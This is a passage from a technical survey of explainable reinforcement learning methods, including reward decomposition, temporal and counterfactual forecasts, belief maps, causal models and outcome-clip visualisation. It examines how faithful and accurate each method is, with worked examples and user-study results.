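HRA calculates the treasure estimate for staying as if the agent will take the treasure next, which gives 0.99 × 15 = 14.85. It calculates the gold estimate as if the agent will take the gold next, which gives 0.99 × 10 = 9.90. The agent can't do both, but HRA adds the two estimates, so staying gets the highest score. The agent faces the same choice at the next step, so it never leaves. Under drQ, both estimates are based on the agent taking the treasure next. Staying is then worth 14.85, slightly less than the 15 for taking the treasure at once, so the agent takes it.

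The HRA agent compares 24.75 with 15 and stays because of the 9.90 for gold, so a chart of these numbers accurately explains its decision. The chart is wrong as a forecast, because it predicts nearly 25 points and the agent collects none. Each bar would be an accurate forecast for an agent that maximized only that bar's reward. After waiting a step, such an agent would get 9.90 for gold or 14.85 for treasure.

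*Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) introduced HRA to help agents learn faster, not to explain them. Separate estimates are easier to learn because each depends on only a few features of the state, and the HRA agent scored above human level at Ms. Pac-Man. The paper says that HRA's target is generally not consistent, meaning that acting on it need not give the best policy. It also tests a version in which every estimate assumes random moves from then on. That version's bars add up properly, but they predict the future of an agent that moves at random.

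*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) works out when agents get stuck like this. With two prizes r₁ and r₂, the agent stays put if the discount γ is greater than both r₁/(r₁ + r₂) and r₂/(r₁ + r₂). For prizes of 15 and 10, the threshold is 0.6. The paper calls such a state an *attractor*. Because an attractor is not a tie between equal options, adding some randomness to the agent does not fix it. In Pac-Boy, a simplified Pac-Man with one estimate per fruit, an agent with γ = 0.9 went to the middle of the maze and stood there until a ghost came close. With γ = 0.4 it played almost perfectly, but a low γ gives distant rewards very little weight, and the agent's play became unstable when the researchers added noise to the rewards.

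HRA overestimates the value of states in which the reward types favour different actions. People are most likely to ask about trade-offs in these states, so HRA's bars tend to be least accurate when people most need them. Readers of a decomposed chart therefore need to know which learning rule produced it. For example, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) used HRA to train the agents for its user studies and described the bars as faithful. The bars do reflect how the agent chose its action, but they may not accurately predict the rewards that follow.

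The fault in drSARSA is milder. Its 0.34 for gold comes from games in which the agent took the gold by accident while exploring. The finished agent no longer explores, so it will never take the gold. The same mechanism produced the "paranoid" agent in the game of cities and forts. Exploring less would shrink the error, but the agent would then rarely try the actions it rejects, and an RDX needs good estimates for those too.

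Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that drQ's estimates converge to the correct values for every reward type. The usual proof for Q-learning requires every update to shrink the error by a fixed factor. They could not find such a guarantee for drQ early in training, but they show that one exists after a finite number of updates. The proof covers agents that store their values in a table, not neural networks. Ties can also make the bars arbitrary. If the treasure and the gold were both worth 10, staying would be worth 9.90 in total, but that could appear as a treasure bar or as a gold bar, depending on which prize the agent chose.

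Laroche and colleagues had already arrived at this rule in 2017 and called it "empathic". *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) compares HRA with a later algorithm, RD², which also assumes the agent will take the action with the highest total.

### Gold on the far side of the cliffs

Cliffworld is a small grid in which Juozapaitis and colleagues could calculate the correct bars exactly. Its reward types are cliffs (−10), gold (+10), treasure (+1 for the small one, +15 for the large one) and a monster (−20 in the paper's text but −2 in a caption). Falling off a cliff, meeting the monster or reaching a treasure ends the game. The best policy is to go around the cliffs to the large treasure.

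They trained one agent with a network version of each of the three rules. At intervals during training, they calculated how much of each reward type the agent's current policy would actually earn, and measured how far the learned values were from those amounts. For drQ and drSARSA, the average deviation fell to nearly zero, and both agents learned the best policy. For HRA, the deviation stayed large.

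The decomposed values also showed what was wrong with the HRA agent. On the square directly below the large treasure, it kept moving right into a wall until the game ran out of time. All the agents had similar treasure values there, but HRA's values included additional gold for every action that did not end the game. Its gold estimate was calculated as if the agent could bump into the wall and then go back for the gold in the cliffs. Going up would have ended the game with the treasure alone. HRA was stuck in the same kind of attractor as in the two-prize example.

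Juozapaitis and colleagues warned that exploration can make drSARSA values unintuitive. The warning is sound in theory, but the values in this test looked much the same as drQ's, so their results don't show exploration causing this problem in practice.

### A lander that follows its shaping rewards

The second test was Lunar Lander, a standard task in which an agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it on a pad. A safe landing earns 100 points, a crash loses 100, and using fuel loses a small amount. The agent also receives *shaping rewards*, small extra rewards that guide it while it learns. The team separated these into four types, for the craft's angle, leg contact with the ground, distance to the pad and speed.

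The drQ and drSARSA agents learned to land safely every time. But when the team took a state close to the pad and compared firing the main engine with doing nothing, the MSX consisted mainly of the shaping rewards for speed and distance. The crash penalty and the landing bonus hardly mattered there or, generally, at other points in the flight. The team had expected crash prevention to dominate near the ground. They argue that designers need to know that the shaping rewards dominate instead, because these rewards are only a means to a safe landing.

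The result may arise partly because an RDX compares two single actions, with the agent following its usual policy after either one. A competent agent that skips one engine burst will normally correct for it and land anyway, so the landing bonus is nearly the same for both actions. A small landing bar therefore doesn't show that the agent is indifferent to crashing.

Large shaping bars should still worry a designer, because they mean either that the shaping can change what the agent prefers or that the estimates are off. As van Seijen and colleagues note, some shaping rewards leave the best policy unchanged. These rewards come from a *potential*, a score for each state. At each step, the agent receives the discounted score of the new state minus the score of the old one. If the final state scores zero, these rewards cancel out over a whole game, apart from the score of the starting state.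 That remainder is the same for every action, so a correctly learned RDX would have no shaping bar.

The HRA agent did not learn to land and instead flew out of the frame or toppled over. Before one crash, according to its RDX, the agent preferred doing nothing to firing the engine because doing nothing avoided penalties for fuel, speed and instability.

HRA also learned very large positive Q-values for some reward types that can only take points away, such as the speed penalty. The team traced this to Adam, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights. Early in training, Adam's changing step sizes could push a penalty's estimate slightly above zero. The algorithm then used that estimate as a target for others, and the error grew. The mistake would have been hard to notice in a single combined Q-value, since a total can be positive for many reasons. Checking the sign of each bar is one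 of the few ways to test a decomposed forecast without a simulator or an exact solution.

These are case studies of two small tasks, and the people who found the faults had designed the method. The studies still make a good case for using the method in debugging, because in each one the bars showed something specific that the researchers had not expected and could then investigate.

### What the label leaves out

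The label "water" on a bar in the chart describes the reward the robot expects, not the evidence behind that expectation. The bar comes entirely from the sign, but the chart would seem to confirm the visitor's belief that the robot saw the puddle.

Reward decomposition would also hide a shortcut, because its bars show which rewards an agent expects but not which features of its input it relies on. A Pong agent's reward could be split into points won and points lost, but the bars would look alike whether the agent followed the ball or the opponent's paddle. Similarly, a music recommender's reward for songs that listeners finish would not explain why it keeps playing one particular song.

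Every point of reward goes into some bar, but an agent can also be driven by an incentive that its designers did not think of as a reward. The algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues adapted adds a bonus for choosing actions unpredictably, which keeps the agent exploring. They had to give this bonus its own reward type so that the bars would add up to the values that train the policy. More often, the unforeseen incentive is counted under a label that doesn't describe it. For example, a bar called "progress" might come from a trick that the progress sensor wrongly registers as progress.

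Some tasks have rewards that don't divide naturally into parts. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) points out that most robotic tasks have a single reward for success or failure. It instead assigns separate rewards to properties of the objects involved, such as shape and colour, and lets the robot choose among high-level actions rather than motor movements. This creates bars by changing the task, so it can't explain a robot that has already learned the original one. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model reads the code of the reward function and splits it into named parts, but it may also label them wrongly.

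### Tracing a bar back to the screen

In *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried to show which parts of the state each bar depends on. One of their tasks was the Atari game Gopher, in which a farmer earns points by hitting a gopher and filling its holes. They first made an ordinary saliency map for each decomposed Q-value. The map for the hole-filling reward highlighted the scoreboard, even though the score changes only after the farmer fills a hole. They call this a fallacy of putting the effect before the cause.

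Their own method trains a *mask* for each reward type, a filter that lets some of the state through and blocks the rest. Together, the masks must let through enough to predict the rewards, but each should let through as little as possible. Different masks should let through different information, and the result should not change when the researchers disturb something they consider irrelevant, such as the scoreboard.

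In the version called R-Mask, the masks are tidy and pick out objects like the farmer and the gopher. They look more convincing than the saliency maps, but the comparison is unfair because the last aim trains the network to ignore the scoreboard. The scoreboard's absence from the masks therefore can't show that an agent trained without that aim would ignore it too. Atrey and colleagues' Amidar agent did depend on its score display, so a saliency map that highlights the scoreboard may be showing a real dependence, even if an unwanted one.

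Lu and colleagues also measured fidelity, their term for how often the agent chose the same action from the masked state as from the full one.

| | Gopher | Ms. Pac-Man |
|---|---|---|
| R-Mask | 84.6% | 65.8% |
| R-Mask without the aims of small and distinct masks | 79.9% | 88.2% |

In Ms. Pac-Man, the information that R-Mask displays would have led to a different action about a third of the time. Dropping the two aims that make the masks easy to read raised agreement by 22 percentage points. In Gopher it lowered agreement slightly, so making masks easier to read does not always make them less faithful.

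A second version, Q-Mask, avoids the problem by letting the agent see only what passes through the masks. On the Atari games its masks were messier, and its best score in Ms. Pac-Man was 19.8, against 27.9 for R-Mask. But on a toy task where the researchers knew the correct answer, Q-Mask came closer to it than R-Mask did, so cleaner-looking masks did not indicate a more accurate method.

### Channels without names

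If nobody can supply a list of reward types, the agent might learn one. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) gave agents only the total reward and had the network divide the return into two or three channels. Many divisions fit the same total, since moving a point from one channel to another leaves the sum unchanged, so the paper added a training term that pushes the channels to favour different actions.

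In the submarine game Seaquest, one of the two learned channels supplied most of the reward when the submarine surfaced to refill its oxygen and drop off divers, and the other when it shot sharks. The researchers interpreted the channels afterwards by watching the game, much as earlier researchers had read meanings into saliency maps, but they also tested their interpretation by letting each channel control the submarine alone. The first kept the submarine near the surface, while the second attacked sharks and soon ran out of oxygen. This is good evidence that the two channels pursue different things, though "sharks" and "oxygen" are still a human summary of what they do. Using three channels would have divided the reward differently, and the game gives no basis for choosing the number of channels.

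On the six games tested, the agents with decomposed rewards did better than Rainbow, the strong algorithm Lin and colleagues had built theirs on. But because the reward channels are unnamed, someone has to work out what their values mean after the agent has learned them, whereas designers who name the reward types fix the meanings beforehand.

### When the reward is due

A Q-value can also be split by time. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone with two routes. The upper one leads to a treasure chest worth 4 points, and the lower one has four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 and 3.52. Split by time step, they are:

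| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Both routes bring 4 points before discounting. The drone prefers the coins because most of them come sooner. Bars for "coins" and "treasure" would show how much reward the drone expects on each route, but not that timing explains its preference.

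To learn these numbers, the network outputs a separate estimate for each of the next N rewards and one more for everything later. The algorithm trains the first estimate on the reward that arrives and each of the others on the next state's estimate for one step less, multiplied by the discount. For example, the reward due five steps from now is due four steps from the next state. As in drQ, all the estimates assume that the agent takes the action with the highest total. When Towers and colleagues trained only the sum of the outputs, the individual estimates did not converge to the right values, for the same reason that Lin and colleagues' channels needed an extra training term.

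The method doesn't require training from scratch. The team trained new agents to imitate finished Atari agents while also learning the split. The new agents scored slightly higher than the originals in all three games, including 399 against 387 in Breakout. However, the forecasts come from the new agent. Its total Q-values were close to the original's, but the original never had an estimate for each step.

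In Space Invaders, one forecast showed a reward about every eight or nine steps, which fits the rate at which the agent can shoot. The first two rewards appeared as sharp peaks, while later ones were spread over several steps, as one would expect when the future is less certain. In Seaquest, firing now brought a reward slightly earlier than doing nothing, and after that the two forecasts were the same. This suggests that an agent that does not fire now will fire soon afterwards. The Q-values of the two actions would have shown a small preference for firing, but not that the actions differed only in when that reward arrived.

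Matching the rhythm of the game is a weak test of accuracy. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) ran a stronger test with a simulated taxi that can run out of fuel and sometimes gets stuck in traffic. For each future step, they predict the probability of events such as picking up the passenger or refuelling. Each event carries a fixed reward, so these probabilities also forecast every kind of reward at every step.

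The forecasts revealed a threshold in the policy. With 10 units of fuel, they showed the taxi collecting the passenger after four or five steps and finishing after about ten. With 9 units, they showed it refueling first and finishing much later. In another state, the taxi preferred a route with roughly an even chance of running out of fuel, which carries a 100-point penalty. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest that designers could use such findings to adjust the penalty.

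These predictors were trained after the policy was finished, so they played no part in the taxi's decisions, though their predictions may be accurate. The HRA agent, by contrast, chose its action using the values in its bars, but those values were wrong as forecasts.

Ruggeri and colleagues calculated the exact probabilities and found that the forecasts' average squared error was below 0.001 for every event. They call the explanations "reliable and trustworthy", but some individual errors were large. For the probability of dropping off the passenger, the largest error was 0.12 for actions the policy selects and 0.44 for actions it rejects. For the probability of an ordinary move, the figures were 0.28 and 0.78. Such large errors are probably rare, but they tend to be worse for rejected actions, and every contrastive explanation needs a forecast for a rejected action.

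## How can an agent show what the rejected action would have led to?

A forecast for a rejected action depends on what the agent would do after taking it. A Q-value assumes that the agent deviates once and then returns to its own policy, so we can't use it to answer the bystander who asked why the cleaning robot did not take the whole route through the puddle. *TalkToAgent* separates requests about a different action at a single moment from requests about a different way of running the system, such as replacing the learned policy with a simple on-off controller.

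The methods also differ in where they get the forecast. Some read it from the numbers the agent used to choose. Others simulate the alternative or use a separate model trained alongside the agent. The source affects whether the contrast can faithfully explain the agent's choice or only accurately predict what each option would lead to.

### Turning a question into a policy

*Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) describes how to turn a person's question into a complete foil policy. The method adds a bonus to the agent's own Q-values:

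Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Q_t is the set of action values the agent learned, and Q_I is a bonus for the actions in the question, meant to be large enough to make the agent choose them. The agent then selects actions in its usual way, but uses the sum of the two, Q_f.

With the sign up, the bystander's route goes right from the bottom left tile, where going up has a Q-value of 6 and going right has 4, so the bonus for going right has to exceed 2. On the next tile, going left has 5 and going right has 3, so the bonus has to exceed 2 again. From the puddle onwards, the route matches what the robot would do anyway.

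The method then simulates both policies with a transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. Classifiers translate the simulated states into concepts that people understand, such as "next to a trap", and the explanation describes how the two policies' consequences differ. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest listing the consequences that only the learned policy has or, for a fuller answer, those that occur under either policy but not both. The bystander needs the fuller answer because both routes reach the dock and only the foil crosses the puddle, which leaves the learned route with no unique consequence to list.

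The bonus fades with distance from the state in question, so that the foil policy gradually returns to the agent's usual behaviour:

w = exp(−(d/σ)²)

Here d is the distance and σ sets how far the foil reaches. A badly chosen σ can produce a foil that doesn't match the question. Suppose σ is one tile and we simply add a bonus of 2.5 for going right. On the first tile, going right then has a value of 6.5 and going up has 6, so the simulated robot goes right. One tile further on, the bonus is only 0.92, so going right has a value of 3.92 and going left has 5. The robot turns back, gets the full bonus again and moves back and forth between the two tiles forever.

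The paper's formula for the bonus also seems to have a sign error. It subtracts the chosen action's immediate reward from the foil action's. The result is negative whenever the foil's reward is lower, so the bonus would then discourage the foil action, which it is meant to promote.

In this method, the agent's Q-values help determine which actions are simulated, and the transition model predicts their consequences. An ordinary Q-learning agent never runs such a simulation when it chooses an action, so the contrast can be an accurate forecast without being the reason for the agent's choice.

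Ruggeri and colleagues object that the forecast needs a fully known model of the environment and follows only the most likely path. The first objection is too strong, because van der Waa and colleagues allow for a learned transition model, although small errors in a learned model build up over a long simulation. The second is more serious. If each of ten moves goes as intended with probability 0.9, the most likely path is the one where all ten do, but its probability is only 0.35. An explanation based on that path leaves out what happens about two times in three. Van der Waa and colleagues mention the option of constructing a chain of possible states instead, but their explanation templates use the single path.

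In one study, 82 people compared pairs of example explanations for an agent crossing a grid with traps, a forest and a monster. They picked the explanation in each pair that better helped them understand the agent, then said which properties had guided their choice. They tended to favour explanations that addressed the agent's strategy rather than a single action, and those that gave ample information.

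This is evidence of what people prefer, since nobody tested whether the participants understood the agent better. The researchers also note that the best single action was usually obvious in such a simple grid, which may have made explanations of it seem trivial. Some of the examples were contrastive and others were not, but contrast was not among the four properties that participants rated. The survey therefore gives stronger support for explaining policies than for explaining them by contrast.

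### A record of expected visits

The belief maps of Yau and colleagues need no simulator. Each Q-value gets a companion map, H(s, a), which records how often the agent expects to visit every combination of state and action after taking action a in state s. Whenever Q-learning corrects a Q-value, the same step corrects the map:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [1(s, a) + γH(s′, a*) − H(s, a)]

Here α is the step size, s′ is the next state and a* is the greedy action in s′. The term 1(s, a) is a map with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. It replaces the reward in the ordinary update.

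For the cleaning robot on its starting tile, with the sign up and no discounting, the two finished maps have a 1 for each of these moves:

| Step | After left | Reward | After right | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bottom middle, go left | −1 | Bottom middle, go right | −5 |
| 2 | Bottom left, go up | −1 | Bottom right, go up | −1 |
| 3 | Middle left, go up | −1 | Middle right, go up | 9 |
| 4 | Top left, go right | −1 | | |
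| 5 | Top middle, go right | 9 | | |
| Total | | 5 | | 3 |

To contrast the two actions, we subtract one map from the other:

G(s, a₀, a₁) = H(s, a₀) − H(s, a₁)

The result has +1 for the five moves on the left-hand route and −1 for the three on the right-hand route. Multiplying each entry by its reward and adding the products gives 2, which equals the robot's preference for left. The map describes the future using only states the robot can observe, so it includes the bottom right tile with the sign up but contains no information about water.

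Yau and colleagues prove that the map and the Q-value always match in this way if both are tables that start at zero. They match at the start, and every later update changes both in the same proportion, so they continue to match. But a false map can also have the right total, so checking the total is not enough to validate a map. Most of the robot's moves lose it one point, so replacing one of these visits with another would leave the total unchanged. The map is reliable because it went through the same updates as the Q-value.

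The recording must happen during training because, by the paper's other theorem, Q-values do not reveal which of several equally good futures the agent expects. The paper concludes that explaining intended outcomes after training is impossible in such cases, but its proof shows only that the Q-values alone do not determine the intended outcome. One could still run the trained agent in a simulator, although its behaviour there may differ from the expectations behind its Q-values, as the blackjack agent's did.

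The difference also appeared in CartPole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Two simulations from the same state followed exactly the same path, but the agent's belief map was spread over many states. The researchers think the map was spread out because the agent received only a coarse version of the cart's position and speed, and so could not identify its exact state. The simulated path was the better forecast, but the belief map was closer to what had shaped the agent's choice.

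In one state of a simulated taxi task, the difference between the maps for the best and second-best actions showed two separate, equally good routes. In another state, it showed that the second-best action would leave the taxi stuck where it was.

The guarantee does not extend to deep networks. The proof requires the map and the Q-value to match at the start of training, and they don't because the network's weights start at random values. A second network, trained to follow the greedy actions of the first, also produces the map, so the map is a separate model of the agent's expectations and no longer an exact record. Yau and colleagues found that the taxi contrasts from the deep version were noticeably fuzzier but similar in meaning. They warn that a wrong map could lead people to attribute a false intention to an agent and then "correct" behaviour that was not at fault.

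The size of the map is another problem. Even after the researchers reduced the possible situations in CartPole to 162 states, the second network had to output 648 numbers. A map of every possible video game screen would be impractically large. They suggest recording expected visits to a few concepts instead, so that a chess program could justify a move by showing that it will lead to a pinned knight.

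### Forecasts that feed the decision

Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, also forecast named features of the future, but they make the agent choose by those forecasts. The designers first name features such as fuel use, distance to a landing pad or damage to a base. For each feature i, the agent learns a forecast xᵢ(s, a), which is the discounted total of that feature if it takes action a and then follows its own policy. A second network, the *combining function* C, turns the forecasts into a Q-value:

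Q(s, a) = C(x₁(s, a), …, xₙ(s, a))

Reward decomposition is the special case in which the features are the reward types and C adds them up. In the general case, C can be any function a network can learn, so the features don't have to be rewards.

The forecasts describe the agent's future behaviour, which itself depends on the forecasts. The algorithm breaks this circle by updating each network separately. It trains the forecasts on the observed feature values plus the forecast for the greedy action in the next state. It trains C on the usual Q-learning target without changing the forecasts. This separation matters for the explanation because, if C's errors could also adjust the forecasts, the number labelled "fuel use" might turn into some other quantity that was more useful for predicting reward.

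To explain a preference, we have to divide the difference between two Q-values among the features. When C is a weighted sum, each feature's share is its weight times the difference in its forecasts. For other functions, Lin and colleagues use *integrated gradients*, a method that moves gradually from a baseline input to the actual one and adds up the effect of each feature along the way. They use the forecasts for the rejected action, b, as the baseline and those for the chosen action, a, as the end point:

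shareᵢ = (xᵢᵃ − xᵢᵇ) ∫₀¹ ∂C/∂xᵢ dt, with the derivative taken at xᵇ + t(xᵃ − xᵇ)

As an invented example, let x₁ be the number of soldiers an agent expects to have, x₂ the strength of each, and C = x₁ × x₂. The chosen action has forecasts (3, 2) and the rejected action has (1, 1), so their Q-values are 6 and 1. We have to decide how much of the difference of 5 comes from x₁ and how much from x₂.

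On the way from (1, 1) to (3, 2), the forecasts are x₁ = 1 + 2t and x₂ = 1 + t. The derivative of C with respect to x₁ is x₂, and its derivative with respect to x₂ is x₁, so:

share of x₁ = (3 − 1) ∫₀¹ (1 + t) dt = 2 × 1.5 = 3

share of x₂ = (2 − 1) ∫₀¹ (1 + 2t) dt = 1 × 2 = 2

The larger army accounts for 3 points of the preference and the stronger soldiers for 2. If we instead change one feature at a time, the split depends on the order. If the number of soldiers changes first, it accounts for 2 points and strength for 3. If strength changes first, it accounts for 1 point and the number of soldiers for 4. Averaging over both orders again gives 3 points for the number of soldiers and 2 for strength, which are the Shapley values with the rejected action as the baseline. The two methods agree for this product, but they can differ for other functions.

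### Adding up and being right

Lin and colleagues call an explanation *sound* if its parts add up to the agent's preference. They describe sound explanations as "certificates" for that preference, but the condition is weak. In the example, giving all 5 points to the number of soldiers would also be sound, as would splitting them 2 and 3 or 4 and 1. Soundness alone therefore does not justify choosing integrated gradients.

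Soundness also does not guarantee that the forecasts are accurate. Suppose the chosen action will bring one soldier of strength 2 instead of three. Its true value is then 2, only 1 more than that of the rejected action. The explanation still shows 3 and 2, because it faithfully describes the calculation that produced the choice, even though that calculation used a false forecast.

The researchers therefore tested the forecasts' accuracy separately. At intervals during training, they took states that the agent visited, simulated what followed each possible action and compared the results with the forecasts. The mean squared error was small by the end of training in all three tasks. In CartPole it was also low at first, because the agent always dropped the pole at once and its future was easy to predict, and it rose sharply before falling again. A low average error can include large errors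 for particular actions, as it did in the taxi forecasts of Ruggeri and colleagues, so it does not show that any single contrast is accurate.

Producing explanations did not make the agents play worse. Over ten training runs each, they matched ordinary deep Q-networks on CartPole and Lunar Lander. In Tug of War, a strategy game that the researchers built from StarCraft II, an agent with 17 features won nearly all its games. An agent with the same network layout but no training on the features failed to learn, probably because all its information about the game had to pass through 17 numbers with no set meaning.

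One pair of CartPole explanations exposed a clear fault in the agent. When the cart was near the right edge of the track, the agent pushed left, and the largest bar was for the cart's position, as it should be. In the mirror-image state, with the cart near the left edge, the agent pushed left again, towards the edge. The bars showed that it gave too much weight to keeping the pole upright and too little to the boundary. The researchers suggest that the agent had rarely met this situation in training.

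Tug of War is played in two lanes, and a player loses when either of their bases falls. In one game, the agent had 1,500 minerals to spend and faced a large attack in the bottom lane. It bought a single building there and lost the base. A comparison with a stronger defence showed that the agent predicted the defence would protect the base, but gave more weight to the damage it predicted it would do later in the top lane. The researchers found that the agent's only training opponent had never beaten it with such an attack, and they recommend training against more varied opponents.

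In both cases, the bars showed a specific weakness that the team could try to fix. But the researchers chose the cases and interpreted the bars themselves, and they leave user studies to future work. Some of their checks also tested only whether the explanations were plausible. In Lunar Lander, for example, they report that the explanations "agreed well with intuition".

The main drawback is that someone has to supply the features. Lin and colleagues argue that this is often easy, since many tasks already have meaningful variables, and that the alternative is to interpret highlights on a screen. Their argument is reasonable for a lander or a strategy game, but less so for a task whose important properties nobody has named. Choosing the number of features also requires a compromise. A single feature equal to the reward would be enough to learn from but would explain nothing, while the larger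 Tug of War agent had 131 features, far too many to read. The researchers shorten such explanations by adapting the minimal sufficient explanations used in reward decomposition.

Of the methods in this section, embedded self-prediction gives the strongest reason to think its contrast comes from the agent's own computation, because changing a forecast can change the agent's choice. Like reward decomposition, though, it doesn't show which parts of the input a forecast depends on.

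### A causal diagram supplied in advance

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) explains an agent's actions through a diagram of causes and effects. Its *action influence model* has variables such as the number of supply depots, friendly units and destroyed enemy units. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second when the agent takes a particular action. A person draws the diagram. While the agent trains, regression models use its stored experience to estimate how strongly each variable affects the next.

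In their StarCraft II example, a user asks why the agent built a supply depot and not a barracks. The software works out an answer in three steps:

1. It follows the arrows from the chosen action to the final goals. More depots allow more units, which destroy more enemy units and buildings.
2. It does the same for the rejected action, using the regression models to simulate the values under which that action would be the better choice.
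3. It keeps the first and last links of each chain and reports the values that differ. The agent has one supply depot, and in the simulated case it has three.

The user reads that building a depot is "more desirable" because it leads to more supply depots, and that the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. The final text omits the number three and any account of what would have gone wrong with a barracks, which serves the same goal. The simulated values belong to a different kind of contrast, about how the state would have to change for the agent to act otherwise.

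A later paper on the same approach, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), acknowledges that the equations model the environment rather than the policy, so they explain why an action would be a good idea but not why the agent chose it. To address this, the paper trains a small decision tree to imitate the agent. It also adds a prediction of the later action that the current one makes possible, such as attacking after training soldiers.

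Both papers tested how often their models correctly predicted the agent's next action. For the causal equations, the predicted action was the one with the largest effect. This table gives the best of three versions of the equations.

| Task | Causal equations | Small decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 97.4% |
| CartPole | 86.0% | 96.8% |
| Taxi | 74.2% | 82.4% |
| Lunar Lander | 72.1% | 72.8% |
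| BipedalWalker | 56.9% | 68.0% |

The tree is better in every task, but it is a separate model from the agent. In Lunar Lander, it would have selected a different action about a quarter of the time, and its basis for that action cannot be the agent's. Even when both select the same action, they may do so on a different basis.

Madumal and colleagues tested their explanations on 120 people, who were divided equally into four groups and watched clips of the StarCraft II agent. One group saw no explanations, and another was told which variables an action was likely to increase. The third and fourth groups saw short and detailed causal explanations, respectively. All participants then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips, scoring two points for a correct answer and one for "I don't know".

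| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| Causal, detailed | 10.20 |
| Causal, short | 10.90 |

The short version did significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.006) and than the list of relevant variables (p = 0.034), but the detailed version did not. The short version's advantage over no explanation was a little more than one extra correct prediction out of eight. Participants also rated the short version as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the list of relevant variables, but there was no significant effect on trust.

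Part of the gain may come from participants learning how the game works. A person who knows that depots allow more units can predict a competent player's moves without knowing anything about this agent in particular. The same ambiguity is clearer in the follow-up study. Its 90 participants did significantly better with the new explanations than with the older causal ones in only one of three scenarios, where 81% of answers were correct compared with 50%. That scenario was a joint building task, and participants were asked what they should do next, not what the agent would do.

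Madumal and colleagues acknowledge that having to supply the diagram is a weakness. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Gajcin, Nair and colleagues, 2021) points out that drawing such a diagram requires expert knowledge and that one may be hard to obtain. It adds that van der Waa and colleagues' method likewise relies on hand-made descriptions of states and outcomes. A wrong diagram is also a danger, because regression can't add a missing arrow, such as one from the wet-floor sign to the robot's route.

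Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, learn the diagram from data. They draw an arrow from one variable to another only if the first still helps predict the second when all the other inputs are known. Their agent also trains on the resulting model, and they argue that this makes the explanations more faithful to the agent's intentions. This is partly plausible, since errors in the model can affect both the policy and the explanation. But the agent need not use the model to select actions after training. Their explanations also follow the most likely path, as van der Waa and colleagues' do, so they have the same weakness when outcomes depend on chance.

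### Two cars on one road

A person can also watch a simulation of the rejected action. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) introduces COViz, which makes video clips of an agent driving on a simulated highway. At each state, the software forces the agent to take its second-best action, then lets it follow its policy for a few more steps. It then reloads the original state and continues with the action the agent preferred. In the clip, a green car shows what the agent did, and a red outline shows where it would have been if it had taken the second-best action.

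The software makes far more clips than anyone could watch, so it ranks them by how much the two final states differ in value:

importance = |V(final state after the chosen action) − V(final state after the rejected action)|

The foil and this ranking come from the agent's own values, but the outcomes come from the simulator. If the simulator is accurate, so is the clip, at least for that one run. However, the agent never computed the outcome shown in the clip and may have expected a quite different one.

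Amitai and colleagues trained three agents with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants watched four scenarios for each agent and judged which of two rewards it prioritised. In the first study, 115 people each saw one kind of explanation. In the second, 49 people saw a different kind for each agent. The table gives the share of correct judgements.

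| | Clips of the agent only | Outcome clips (COViz) | Reward bars | Outcome clips and reward bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 31% | 42% | 45% | 64% |
| Second study | – | 40% | 48% | 63% |

In both studies, the combination did significantly better than either explanation alone, and the difference between outcome clips and reward bars was not significant. Participants in the second study always saw the combination last, so practice could have helped, but this can't explain the first study's result. The researchers suggest that the bars show why the agent prefers an action and the clips show what would have happened otherwise.

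The paper describes both single explanations as better than random guessing, which is true only if the question offered more than two answers, since guessing between two rewards would be right half the time. The results support the combination much more clearly than they support outcome clips alone. The task also tested only whether people could infer the reward settings, so it doesn't show whether they could predict what the car would do next.

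In the second study, participants performed best with the combination, yet 53% ranked it last and 57% ranked the outcome clips first. One participant called the combination "too confusing". This mismatch between preference and performance is a good reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from the preference survey by van der Waa and colleagues.

Like Q-values, the clips cover only one forced deviation. When Amitai and colleagues first chose states by the gap between two Q-values, the car often returned to its original path immediately, and the two halves of the clip looked almost the same. Ranking by the final states avoids this, but it favours dramatic moments over typical ones. When states were chosen by how often they occur and were not very informative, only the combination did better than chance. The researchers suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead of one. *Counterfactual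 Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the method works only with a fixed list of actions, and not with actions such as turning a wheel by any angle.

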